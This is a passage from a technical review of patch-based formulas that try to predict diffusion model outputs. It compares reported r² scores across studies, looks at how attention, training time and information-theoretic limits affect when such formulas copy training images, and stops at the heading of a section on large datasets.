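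*The definition of r²* could make Kamb and Ganguli's scores higher if they used the squared correlation, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.66. For a squared correlation of 0.90 to correspond to a coefficient of determination of 0.66, the formula's pictures would need about 1.4 times the network's contrast, less than half of it, or a brightness error of half a standard deviation. Errors that large would be obvious in Kamb and Ganguli's side-by-side pictures. The definition also can't explain the gap between 0.66 and 0.39, since both of those studies appear to use the coefficient of determination.

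Taking means instead of medians probably contributes something. Niedoba and colleagues report a standard error of 0.01 over 1,000 seeds, which implies a standard deviation of very roughly 0.3 between seeds. No seed can score above 1 and the mean is 0.66, so the scores probably extend further below the mean than above it, which would make the median higher than the mean.

*The number of sampling steps* affects the score. When Kamb and Ganguli cut their attention-free U-Net from 150 steps to 20, the ELS score fell from 0.90 to 0.82. However, Niedoba and colleagues used a more accurate sampler than the 20-step one and still got 0.66. Shang and colleagues used only 10 steps, which may have lowered their score more. In their ImageNet tests, going from 10 steps to 100 changed the score of Lukoianov's formula by at most about 0.06, but they did not run this test on ELS.

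*Class labels* make the formula's task easier. Kamb and Ganguli's CIFAR-10 networks take a label, which narrows the ELS search to one class, while Niedoba and colleagues search the whole training set. Yet the formula matches Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net with attention at only 0.77, even though that network also takes labels. It matches their ResNets for digits and faces, which take no labels, at 0.94 and 0.96. On ImageNet, labels raised the score of Lukoianov's formula by less than 0.1. Labels may account for part of the gap on CIFAR-10, but not all of it.

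Kamb and Ganguli's networks have no *normalization layers*, but NCSN++ does, as do standard diffusion U-Nets. This difference could help explain why ELS fits Kamb and Ganguli's networks better than anyone else's, but not why ELS scores 0.66 against NCSN++ in one study and 0.39 against the same design in another. None of these studies compares two networks that differ only in normalization, so the size of the effect is unknown.

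*Patch calibration* is the hardest candidate to assess, because each group did it differently. Kamb and Ganguli fitted the patch sizes to each attention-free network they tested, while Niedoba and colleagues fitted them to DDPM++ and tested on NCSN++. Shang and colleagues describe estimating them from the receptive field of a pretrained U-Net. A poor choice can make the results much worse, as the jump from 0.38 to 0.67 for Lukoianov's formula on AFHQ shows.

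Patch-size calibration does not explain all of the drop in scores, because the two controls, the optimal denoiser and the Wiener filter, have no patch size and their scores also fall. Against NCSN++, the Wiener filter scores 0.72 in one study and 0.46 in the other, a drop of 0.26, while ELS drops by 0.27. Most of ELS's drop therefore probably comes from something the two formulas share, such as the sampler settings or the version of the network. But the optimal denoiser and Lukoianov's formula each drop by only about 0.09, so whatever changed did not affect all formulas equally.

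A borrowed schedule needn't be disastrous either, since Kamb and Ganguli's 0.77 against the U-Net with attention came from their ResNet's patch sizes.

The evidence rules out attention, the definition of r², the step count and class labels as sole causes. Normalization can't account for the whole spread, and calibration alone is very unlikely to. Several of these factors together could produce the spread, and two further differences may add to it. The first is training time, since *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* finds that agreement with patch formulas peaks early and then declines. The second is the border rule. Shang and colleagues describe ELS as comparing each patch with every patch in the training set. If they implemented it that way, their version lacks the positional information that Kamb and Ganguli's version gets from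 zero-padding. That information matters most at high noise, when the layout forms.

Two more runs would separate most of these causes. One would test Kamb and Ganguli's own code against NCSN++, and the other would test the version by Niedoba and colleagues against Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet. If the scores depended on the network, the cause would lie in architecture or training, and if they depended on the code, it would lie in calibration, sampling or scoring.

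## Networks with attention

Self-attention is one possible reason why ELS matches some networks better than others. The formula assumes locality, but a network with attention can use the whole image at every noise level.

### How attention links distant positions

An attention layer takes a feature vector h_q for every position q in the image and computes

$$\text{out}_p=\sum_q a_{pq}\,Vh_q,\qquad a_{pq}=\frac{\exp\!\big((Qh_p)\cdot(Kh_q)/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{r}\exp\!\big((Qh_p)\cdot(Kh_r)/\sqrt d\big)}.$$

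The network learns the matrices Q, K and V, and d is the dimension of the vectors Qh_p and Kh_q. The attention weight a_pq is large when the "query" Qh_p lines up with the "key" Kh_q. The distance between p and q doesn't appear in the formula, so one layer can link opposite corners of the image as easily as two neighbouring pixels.

Attention undermines the derivation of LS. If the output at p can depend on every pixel, the patch is the whole image, and the best denoiser copies training images. The design of the network then doesn't explain why it would produce anything new.

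Attention can still act locally if the large weights fall on nearby positions. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 images and compared their attention weights. With 10 images, all positions attended to much the same set of positions, whereas with 100,000 each attended mainly to its neighbours. They then restricted attention in the first six of twelve layers to windows of 3 to 13 pixels. This narrowed the gap between denoising quality on training images and on new ones. It also improved the generated images with 10,000 training images, but not with 100,000.

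Even the restricted network was not local in Kamb and Ganguli's sense. Its six layers with those windows can together carry information 21 pixels in every direction, on images 32 pixels wide, and its other six layers had no windows. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that information also spreads beyond the windows in pretrained transformers whose attention it restricts in this way. These networks depend more on nearby pixels than on distant ones, but the derivation of LS assumes a strict limit.

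The preference also depends on the noise level. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, let trained transformers see only some of the patches in a noisy image and measured how much worse they denoised one target patch. The number of patches needed for a fixed accuracy grew with the noise, as it does for the patch formulas. The researchers also compared ways of choosing the patches:

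- At high noise, simply taking the nearest patches worked about as well as taking those with the largest attention weights, and sometimes better.
- At low noise, the attention weights chose better than distance, average gradients or pixel covariance did. They also chose better than the same weights averaged over many images.

The low-noise result shows that the patch formulas lack attention's ability to choose different pixels for each picture. LS, ELS and the formulas with flexible patches use one patch shape for each pixel and noise level, whatever the picture contains. In one example from *SDiT* (2026), most of the attention from the central patch stayed nearby, but some followed the outline of a heart-shaped object and its reflection. Sensitivity maps averaged over a thousand images, such as those used to build PSPC-Flex, would hardly show such links, because the links appear in different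 places in different images.

### A test on a public U-Net

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formulas with a public U-Net with self-attention that another researcher had trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels. They reused the patch sizes they had calibrated on their CIFAR-10 ResNet, "to minimize bias". The table gives the median r² over 100 seeds.

| Network's sampling steps | ELS | LS | Optimal denoiser | Seeds on which the patch formula beat the optimal denoiser |
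|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 92% |

The schedule came from a different network, so fitting cannot explain the match. Using that schedule may even have lowered the score, because the U-Nets without attention matched larger patches than the ResNet did early in sampling.

The public network differed from their own attention-free U-Net in design and training history as well as attention, and its schedule was borrowed, so the drop from the U-Net's ELS score of 0.90 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of attention. Isolating that effect would require training the same U-Net with and without attention and calibrating the formula on both. The later ELS score against NCSN++ doesn't isolate it either, because Niedoba and colleagues changed much else as well.

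LS and ELS tie at a median of 0.77, so the test does not show whether equivariance matters in this network. ELS led by 0.03 for the U-Net without attention. Attention might help a network locate each pixel, which would favour LS, but a test with 100 seeds and a borrowed schedule is too little evidence for that. The two formulas may also have produced different pictures despite their equal medians.

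### Three kinds of outcome

Kamb and Ganguli sorted the pairs of pictures by eye into three rough classes:

- *Both pictures are incoherent and alike.* The network produces no recognizable object, and its picture strongly resembles the formula's.
- *The network's picture is coherent but unlike the formula's.* The pixel values are somewhat correlated, but a viewer would see little resemblance.
- *The network's picture is a coherent version of the formula's.* The formula produces a patchwork of colours and textures. The network's picture has an object in the same place, with sharper separation from a smoother background.

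In the largest class, the network appears to carve an object out of the patchwork. This suggests that attention, or whatever else sets this network apart, mostly reorganizes a layout that local information already determines. But this is only an impression, because Kamb and Ganguli do not report how many pictures fell into each class or how each class scored.

A median of 0.77 conceals these differences, because it is the same whether the unlike pairs score 0.6 or 0.1, provided they make up fewer than half the seeds and all score below 0.77. The score also tends to be high when the network and the formula both produce incoherent pictures, so a network that produced fewer of them could get a lower median. Since r² mostly reflects large-scale layout, a pair can score well even if only one of the two pictures contains a recognizable dog. For attention networks, the scores would be more informative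 if researchers reported them separately for coherent and incoherent outputs.

### A theory with one attention layer

Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, tried to derive the best denoiser for a convolutional network that ends in a single attention layer. In their model, a function g turns each noisy patch into a vector, and attention mixes the vectors:

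$$F_p(z)=g(z_{\Omega_p})+\sum_q a_{pq}\,g(z_{\Omega_q}),\qquad a_{pq}\propto\exp\!\big(g(z_{\Omega_p})\cdot g(z_{\Omega_q})\big).$$

This is the attention formula with Q, K and V fixed to the identity matrix. The goal is to find the g that brings F closest to the true score.

For a purely convolutional network, the problem splits into a separate small problem for each possible patch u, which is why ELS has a closed form. With attention, it no longer splits, because g(u) affects the output wherever u occurs and at every other position that gives u some weight, and the weights themselves depend on g. Finn and colleagues state the condition that the best g must satisfy and call a general closed-form solution intractable.

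They get further by assuming "top-1" attention, in which each position p uses only the position p* with the largest weight. They also assume that patches in an image are independent of one another and that g averages to zero. Their result is

$$F(u)=\nabla_{u_0}\log\sum_p\Big[P\big(z_{\Omega_p}=u\big)+P\big(z_{\Omega_{p^*}}=u\big)\Big],$$

where u₀ is the centre pixel of u and P is the probability density of noisy patches. Without the second term, this is ELS written as a score. Finn and colleagues interpret the second term as a pull towards the best-matching patch in the current image, which would make different parts of a picture consistent with each other.

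The formula supports that reading only loosely. Its output depends only on the patch u, as in ELS, so the rest of the image cannot affect it. The independence assumption also conflicts with the purpose of attention. If patches were independent, the rest of the image would contain no information about the patch at p, and the best denoiser would ignore it. In addition, with Q and K fixed to the identity, a patch may select itself. This always happens when the vectors have equal length, because a vector's dot product with itself is then the largest. The two terms become equal, and the formula reduces to ELS.

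The accompanying experiment gives clearer evidence about attention. Finn and colleagues made 2,048 images of 4 by 4 pixels, each divided into four blocks of 2 by 2. Each block contains two of four colours, paired by one of three rules, such as red with green and yellow with blue. All four blocks in an image follow the same rule. The convolutional network processes each block separately, so it cannot coordinate them.

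| Model | Images with consistent pairs |
|---|---|
| Random choice of pairs | 5.38% |
| Convolution only | 10.88% |
| With top-1 attention | 21.64% |
| With fixed query and key matrices | 25.44% |
| With learned Q, K and V | 64.03% |

A single attention layer therefore makes distant blocks agree much more often, but most of the gain comes from the learned matrices that the theory leaves out. The two variants closer to the theory reached at most about 25%, though top-1 attention was also harder to train. More than a third of the best model's images still broke the rule.

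The dataset is also a weak test of originality. If each colour pair has one fixed arrangement, as the description suggests, only 3 × 2⁴ = 48 consistent images exist. The 2,048 training images would almost certainly include all of them, so every consistent sample would be a copy of a training image.

Finn and colleagues did not run their formula from a seed and compare the resulting image with a network's, so they have no result comparable to the r² of 0.77. Large networks also have many attention layers, each working on features that earlier layers have mixed. Finn and colleagues fairly describe their work as a preliminary step.

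### Later theories of attention

Later papers explain parts of what attention does, but none provides a counterpart to ELS for networks with attention. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) studies how a transformer trained on Gaussian mixtures learns the best denoiser, which is known in advance. *Fractals made Practical* (2026) proves that the attention weights limit how strongly one patch can influence another through attention. It adds that in a U-Net, the direct links between stages keep neighbouring patches connected even after attention has become local.

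Kang and colleagues come closest to connecting the patch formulas with transformers. They split local denoising into gathering the relevant context and predicting the clean patch from it. The patch formulas take the context from a fixed patch and predict with a weighted average of training patches. Kang and colleagues propose that in a transformer, attention gathers the context and the layers between attention layers predict the clean patch.

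In one experiment, Kang and colleagues took the patches that a transformer with 131 million parameters weighted most heavily and gave only those to a separately trained transformer with 459 million. The patches were useful to the larger network too. If networks trained on the same data rely on the same context, a single formula could derive that context from the data and apply to many networks. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their framework and networks with many layers is indirect, and they do not predict finished pictures from seeds.

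*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, published in November 2026, still lists attention-based models as a next step for the theory. One difficulty is finding the right constraint. Attention is so flexible that the best denoiser it allows may be close to the optimal denoiser, which copies training images. A useful constraint has to let distant parts of an image influence one another without letting them all copy from the same training image.

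### Prompts that act locally

A prompt is another source of long-range influence, since one word can affect every pixel. The patch formulas handle only a single class label. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends locality to prompts with several parts. In a *local conditional score*, the score at a pixel depends on only some of the other pixels and only some of the conditions.

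Bradley proves that this property goes together with a particular structure in the data. Suppose that each condition c_j controls its own region M_j of the image, independently of the rest:

$$p(x\mid c)=p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_j p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j).$$

Adding independent noise to each pixel preserves this product. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the term for M_j contributes to the derivative with respect to a pixel in M_j. The score at that pixel therefore depends only on the pixels in M_j and on c_j. Conversely, a score with this pattern of dependence implies a distribution of this form.

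Bradley tested the idea on rendered scenes of simple objects, to see whether U-Nets trained on scenes with up to three objects could place more. The networks all took object locations as input but differed in how they received them. The table shows the largest number of objects each network could place at least sometimes.

| Location input | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
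|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one random object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, local design | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all coordinates, local design | not tested | 9 | not tested |

In the network that managed seven objects, the score near each location responded mainly to the condition for that location, while in the networks that failed it responded to distant conditions or to none. The causal evidence comes from the rows with a local design, for which Bradley kept the training data and the type of input but built local dependence into the network. This raised the limit from two objects to nine in one case and from three to nine in the other.

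The conditions had most of their effect at high noise, where the positions of objects form. At low noise, all the networks, like the patch formulas, denoised locally and made little use of the conditions.

The evidence from SDXL, a large text-to-image model, is weaker. Bradley's prompt described a horse between a dog and a cat. Each output pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise, but each word had almost the same influence across the picture. The model rarely put all three animals where the prompt asked. Inside the network, concepts of different kinds, such as animals and art styles, were somewhat more separate. Similarity within a category was 1.4 to 1.6 times the similarity between categories. The ratio for raw pixels was 1.42, so some layers separated the categories hardly better than raw pixels did.

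For scenes like the rendered ones, Bradley's result suggests a simple extension of LS that averages, at each pixel, only over training patches whose nearby conditions match those near that pixel. This could put nine objects in the right places, but it would not make any of them coherent, because the method would still select training patches separately for each pixel.

### What a formula for whole objects would need

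Finn's coloured blocks are simple enough to show what is missing. If k is the pairing rule, U_k the set of blocks it allows and z_b the noisy values in block b, the best denoiser for these images is

$$D_b(z)=\sum_k P(k\mid z)\,\frac{\sum_{u\in U_k}e^{-\|z_b-u\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,u}{\sum_{u\in U_k}e^{-\|z_b-u\|^2/2\sigma^2}},\qquad P(k\mid z)\propto\prod_{b=1}^{4}\sum_{u\in U_k}e^{-\|z_b-u\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

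The fraction is a patch formula that uses one block at a time. The probability P(k|z) combines evidence from all four blocks and is the same everywhere in the image. Suppose the evidence in each noisy block favours the correct rule over each of the other two by 3 to 1. One block alone gives the correct rule a probability of 60%, while all four give it 98%. The rule is the same for every block, but different blocks can use different pairs.

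The same structure connects two formulas from earlier sections. If k has only one possible value, the blocks share no information and are as independent as distant patches in LS. If k identifies a single training image, the formula becomes the optimal denoiser and copies training images. To produce a coherent new object, k must carry an intermediate amount of information, such as a shared pose, viewpoint or number of legs. A class label is one shared variable that the user supplies, but the three-legged trousers show that the label alone isn't enough to make an object coherent.

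For photographs, nobody has a list of the variables that the parts of an object share, so a formula would have to extract them from the training images. It would also have to choose its context separately for each picture, as attention does at low noise. This complicates the posterior weights, because if the noisy image determines which pixels the formula compares, the choice of pixels is itself evidence about the clean image. The weights then depend on more than the squared distance over the chosen pixels.

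The public U-Net is a demanding test of any such formula. The formula should improve on ELS most for the seeds where the network generates a coherent object and ELS produces only a patchwork, and it should predict which object appears.

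## Agreement early and late in training

Patch formulas match networks with attention better early in training than late. Kamb and Ganguli's score of 0.77 was for a fully trained U-Net. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, they and Henry Hunt tracked this match in U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers over 400 epochs (passes through the training images). The median r² between formula and network was about 0.85 to 0.93 after 30 epochs and then slowly fell. The paper also derives the patch size at which a formula starts to copy its training images.

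### Guessing an image from partial information

The paper treats denoising as a guessing game. Each pixel p receives an observation c_p, which contains only part of the information in the noisy image z. The formula works out how probable each training image is given that observation, and averages the training images' values at p:

$$D_p(z;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid c_p)\,x_i(p),\qquad P(x_i\mid c_p)=\frac{P(c_p\mid x_i)}{\sum_j P(c_p\mid x_j)}.$$

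Hunt and colleagues call these Bayesian information restricted diffusion models. If the observation is the whole image, the formula is the optimal denoiser, and if it is a patch around p, the formula is LS. Shifting the image by a random amount before cutting out the patch gives ELS, since the formula must then estimate the shift as well as the image. The observation can also be something other than a patch, such as a few numbers that summarize the whole image.

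### Scores after 30 and 400 epochs

The transformer in the experiments has eight blocks and cuts images into squares of 4 by 4 pixels. The U-Net has self-attention at a resolution of 16 by 16. Each network trained on 10,000 images, and the formula used the same images.

The patch sizes came from denoising held-out images, not from the networks. Each output pixel has its own patch at each noise level. Hunt and colleagues enlarged each patch by at least four pixels or 5% at a time, adding pixels in order of their weight in the Wiener filter. For CIFAR-10, they instead used ELS, because it did better than LS early in training. To save computation, they used square patches of a single size at each noise level.

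| Dataset and network | Median r², 30 epochs | Median r², 400 epochs | Squared error, 30 epochs | Squared error, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, transformer | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| CelebA, U-Net | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 0.901 | 0.870 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| MNIST, transformer | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.066 | 0.113 |
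| MNIST, U-Net | 0.847 | 0.800 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| FashionMNIST, transformer | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.076 | 0.068 |
| FashionMNIST, U-Net | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

These are high scores for networks that can use the whole image, and the transformers match the formula slightly better than the U-Nets. The decline is small except on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, the squared error improves while r² falls.

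The U-Nets came closest to the formula after about 10 epochs on all four datasets. The transformers came closest after about 15 epochs on digits and clothing and 30 on photographs and faces. But the U-Nets trained on batches of 32 images and the transformers on batches of 64, so the U-Nets made twice as many parameter updates per epoch. Both designs came closest after roughly the same number of updates, between 2,300 and 4,700.

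Even by the end of their 400 epochs, these networks had processed only 4 million images, while Kamb and Ganguli's CIFAR-10 networks processed 15 million in 300 epochs on a larger dataset. The match might have fallen further with more training.

The networks' outputs were unstable early in training, especially in overall colour. Hunt and colleagues stabilized them by averaging the parameters from the last five epochs and by training the networks to predict a mixture of image and noise. This makes the early scores harder to interpret, because they describe smoothed networks. An ordinary snapshot at epoch 10 would probably match less well.

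The tables also contain no scores for the Wiener filter. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, so a network at epoch 10 may still be close to linear. If the filter also scored 0.9 at that stage, the match would be weak evidence that the network relies on patches.

Third, the squared errors on CIFAR-10 at 400 epochs are close to the 0.042 that Niedoba and colleagues found for PSPC-Flex against NCSN++, but their r² was 0.67 and the values here are 0.87 and 0.88. If both groups scaled pixels the same way, the formulas were about equally close to their networks, and most of the difference in r² comes from how each group calculated and averaged it.

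### Networks trained on separate images

Hunt and colleagues repeated Kadkhodaie and colleagues' test and added formulas to the comparison. They took two non-overlapping sets of 10,000 images, trained a U-Net and a transformer on each, and built a patch formula from each. Starting from the same noise, all six produced very similar images. The evidence that all six match is mainly visual, because the published scores compare each network with its formula but not with the other networks.

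The two formulas had no images in common, so neither they nor the networks can have been copying. This matters because a formula could match a network just by copying the same training images.

The agreement doesn't show that any of the six models had learned the data well. Maillard and Goldt found that linear models can agree before learning the strongest pattern in the data, because that pattern contributes only about 1/d of the agreement, where d is the number of pixel values.

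### When a patch gives its image away

Whether a patch formula copies depends on how much a noisy patch reveals about the image it came from. For a noisy patch u from training image x_c, we can measure this by comparing the posterior weight of x_c with that of all the other images.

1. Averaged over unrelated images, P(u|x) equals P(u), the overall probability density of the patch. The wrong images together therefore contribute about N·P(u) to the total.
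2. The right image contributes P(u|x_c), which is usually larger than P(u). The average logarithm of the ratio P(u|x_c)/P(u) is by definition the mutual information I between noisy patch and image.
3. The odds in favour of the right image are therefore typically

$$\frac{P(u\mid x_c)}{N\,P(u)}\approx\frac{e^{I}}{N}.$$

If I is greater than ln N, the right image outweighs all the others combined, and the formula memorises. If I is smaller, about N·e^(−I) images remain plausible, and the formula averages over them.

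For 50,000 images, ln N is 10.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A patch that carries 8 nats leaves about 17 plausible images, while with 13 nats the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of the right image.

Hunt and colleagues prove a sharper version using the random energy model from statistical physics. They show that the entropy of the posterior weights, which measures how spread out they are, equals ln N − I below the boundary and zero above it. The same boundary applies to a noisy image from outside the training set, but the weights then collapse onto a wrong image.

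The transition is sharp only when ln N is large. The corrections are of order (ln ln N)/ln N, which is 0.22 for 50,000 images, so in practice a formula moves gradually from averaging to copying.

### How the critical patch grows

The simplest case is a grey image whose pixels are independent Gaussians with variance s². Each noisy pixel then carries ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats, and a patch of width L carries L² times as much. Setting this equal to ln N gives the critical width:

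$$L_c=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{\ln(1+s^2/\sigma^2)}}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma}{s}\sqrt{2\ln N}\quad\text{at high noise}.$$

With s = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Noise level σ | Nats per pixel | Critical width, 50,000 images | Critical width, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.629 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

This explains why patches have to shrink during generation. As the noise falls, each pixel carries more information, so fewer pixels are enough to identify the image. A formula that kept its 19-pixel patches from σ = 2 down to σ = 1 would receive about 40 nats, nearly four times the limit, and would copy. For a whole 32 by 32 pixel image, the same calculation puts the boundary at σ = 3.4, below which the optimal denoiser can usually identify a single image.

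More data helps very little. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 images raises ln N from 10.8 to 11.5 and widens the patch by only 3%. A square patch whose width must be an odd number of pixels would often not change. Doubling the width requires quadrupling ln N, which means raising the number of images to the fourth power, from 50,000 to about 6 × 10¹⁸.

Pixels in real images are correlated, so a patch carries less information than the table assumes. Two pixels with variance 1 carry 0.69 nats between them at σ = 1 if they are independent, but 0.58 if their correlation is 0.9. Hunt and colleagues use the covariance of the patch to bound the information from above:

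$$I\le\tfrac12\sum_k\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where the λₖ are the variances of the patch's principal components. Equality holds for Gaussian data. Less information means a larger critical patch, so the bound gives a minimum for L_c. The researchers also prove that L_c grows as σ√(ln N) at high noise for a wide class of images. The statistics must be the same at every position, each pixel must have limited variance, and the entropy must grow in proportion to the image's area. That L_c never increases as the noise falls holds without any such assumptions.

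### The boundary on real images

To test the boundary, Hunt and colleagues took 5 by 5 colour patches from CIFAR-10 and CelebA images, using training sets of N = 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 images. At each noise level they measured how far a patch narrowed down the training images, as ln N minus the entropy of the posterior weights. The theory predicts that as the noise falls, this quantity rises along the same curve for every training set, then levels off at that set's ln N once a patch identifies a single image.

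The measurements followed this pattern on both datasets. Nobody can compute the true mutual information for photographs, so the theoretical curves show the Gaussian upper bound, and the measured values lay close to or below it. Since an upper bound allows any value beneath it, the photographs test the shape of the transition better than its exact location. The published evidence consists of plots, with no numerical measure of the error.

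A more exact test used 10,000 artificial images drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of grey CelebA faces, for which the mutual information is known. The measured and predicted values agreed closely while the prediction was below ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Beyond that point the measured value stopped following the prediction, because a patch can't narrow 10,000 images down to fewer than one.

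They also measured how the critical width changes with noise on MNIST and on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They used the width at which about ten images remain plausible, because the estimates are more reliable just below the boundary. The covariance bound predicted this width well, even for digits, which are far from Gaussian.

### Whether large images need impossible amounts of data

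A patch formula works only if a patch small enough to avoid copying is also large enough to denoise well. The range over which the Wiener filter gathers information is a reasonable minimum for the patch width. If the power at frequency k falls as 1/k^α, this range grows as σ^(2/α). For α = 2 it grows in proportion to σ, as the critical width does, so a training set that is adequate for small images remains adequate for large ones. The optimal denoiser would instead need a number of images that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

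In real photographs α is slightly below 2, and the range needed grows a little faster than the critical width, so ln N has to grow as the image width to the power 2 − α. Hunt and colleagues describe this as a mild form of the curse of dimensionality, but its severity depends on α. If 10,000 images are just enough at a width of 32 pixels, a width of 1,024 pixels would require about 450,000 images for α = 1.9 and about 200 billion for α = 1.7. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of this growth in their experiments, but their images were small.

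### What changes after the peak

Networks drift away from the formula after the peak, and the evidence suggests that they are mostly learning structure that the two training sets share rather than copying training images. In the examples that Hunt and colleagues show, a transformer at 30 epochs produces patch mosaics much like the formula's. By 300 epochs it produces coherent pictures whose distant parts fit together, and changing the training images still has little effect on them.

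Work on training time also suggests that copying comes much later. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey faces and tracked both the quality of the generated images and the share of copies. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, whatever the number of training images. Copies began to appear after about 300 updates per training image, so the delay grew in proportion to the dataset:

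| Training images | Good images from | Copies from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
| 10,000 | 100,000 updates | 3 million updates |
| 30,000 | 100,000 updates | 9 million updates |

Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before copying grew in proportion to the number of training images, even when they used the entire training set for every update. Every network had then seen each of its images equally often, so more frequent repetition doesn't explain why small datasets lead to copying sooner.

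They explain this by dividing the score of a finite training set into a smooth part, which depends little on the particular images, and a jagged part, which depends on them heavily. Networks learn the smooth part first. In a simplified network that can be solved exactly, the two parts correspond to two separate groups of learning speeds, and the slower group becomes slower as the dataset grows.

Hunt and colleagues' networks made at most 125,000 updates on 10,000 images, far fewer than 3 million. The comparison is rough because they used training algorithms from the Adam family, which need fewer updates than the plain gradient descent used for the table. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) supports the general picture. It reports that even on CIFAR-10 it was hard to find a setup that gave reasonable images and eventually led to copying within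 a feasible amount of training, and conjectures that most practical models would take too long to reach copying.

This gives networks a way to avoid copying that the patch formulas lack. A formula avoids copying only by restricting information, whereas a network can have access to the whole image and not yet have learned to use it. The boundary at ln N therefore applies to formulas, and nobody has shown that it holds for trained networks. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) studies networks more directly, by estimating information from a few independently trained ones and fitting scaling laws across both copying and generalization.

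Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't capture biases that come from architecture or from the course of training, such as a bias towards linearity. A restricted-information formula always averages training images with the exact posterior weights, so it can't act like a Wiener filter just because a linear function is easier to learn. The formula also doesn't include training time, so the theory can't predict when the match between the formula and the trained network will peak.

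The framework could represent some of the long-range structure, though. It limits how much information a pixel receives, but that information can come from anywhere in the image. With 10,000 training images, each pixel has 9.2 nats available. Whether a pair of trousers has two legs or three is at most 0.7 nats of information, so a formula could include it by using a slightly smaller patch. Hunt and colleagues tested only local observations. Choosing useful global ones is the same unsolved problem as finding the variables that the parts of an object share.

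### Where networks miss the minimum

The patch formulas differ from the optimal denoiser in the same way for every noisy image. But *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that large trained networks appear to differ from it mainly where they had no training examples.

Their argument starts from the fact that, in d dimensions, noise of level σ almost always has a length close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and σ = 1, the length is about 55, give or take 0.7. The noisy copies of a training image therefore lie on a thin shell around it, and the shells of different images hardly overlap except at high noise. The network learns what to output on these shells, where the right answer is nearly always the image at the centre.

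During sampling, the sample soon leaves the shells around the training images. Song and colleagues divided the distance from a sample to a training image by σ√d, which gives 1 for a point on that image's shell. For a large transformer trained on ImageNet, even the ratio closest to 1 across all training images quickly rose above 1 during sampling. From then on, the network's inputs came from a region where it had effectively never trained.

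Researchers compared four sizes of the same transformer with the optimal denoiser. Larger networks were closer to it on the shells but further from it off the shells. When they started the largest network from a training image with noise added, up to about 80% of the way to pure noise, it consistently returned the original image. The same network generates new pictures when it starts from pure noise.

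A further experiment trained networks to imitate the optimal denoiser for one small set of images, using noisy inputs made either from those images or from a much larger set. The networks generalized when the inputs came from the small set, but when the inputs came from the larger set they copied, whatever their architecture. Song and colleagues conclude that networks can generalize because training does not constrain their output between the shells.

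They present this as an alternative to accounts based on architecture, but acknowledge that it leaves open what networks output where training constrains them little. Locality is a plausible part of the answer. In their experiments, networks with more convolution produced better images for a given training loss, although transformers reached a lower loss with the same computation. Nguyen and colleagues' results on image restoration also fit, since their local formula matched networks least well on new images at low noise, where training constrains the output least.

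The division is probably less sharp in smaller networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 differed clearly from the optimal denoiser at intermediate noise levels, even on noisy training images.

A single patch formula can hardly describe how a large network late in training behaves on both noisy training images and other inputs. With small patches, the formula recovers the original from a noisy training image less reliably than the network does, and with large patches it copies training images everywhere, unlike the network. The formula can still predict finished pictures, because sampling takes place mostly off the shells where noisy training images lie, so a test on those images would underrate it.

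The network's output off the shells also depends on more than the training images and the architecture. Song and colleagues examined REPA, a training method that pushes a network's internal features towards those of a separately trained image encoder. REPA barely changed the network's output on the shells but changed it much more elsewhere, and image quality improved substantially. A formula computed only from the training images would give the same prediction with and without REPA.

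## Large datasets and latent spaces

Most of the seed-by-seed tests so far used images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, from collections of 70,000 or fewer. Practical image generators train on far more images, and many work on compressed images and follow text prompts. Researchers have run the formulas on a large dataset by searching only part of it, but there is much less evidence about compressed images and prompts.

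### Searching part of the training set

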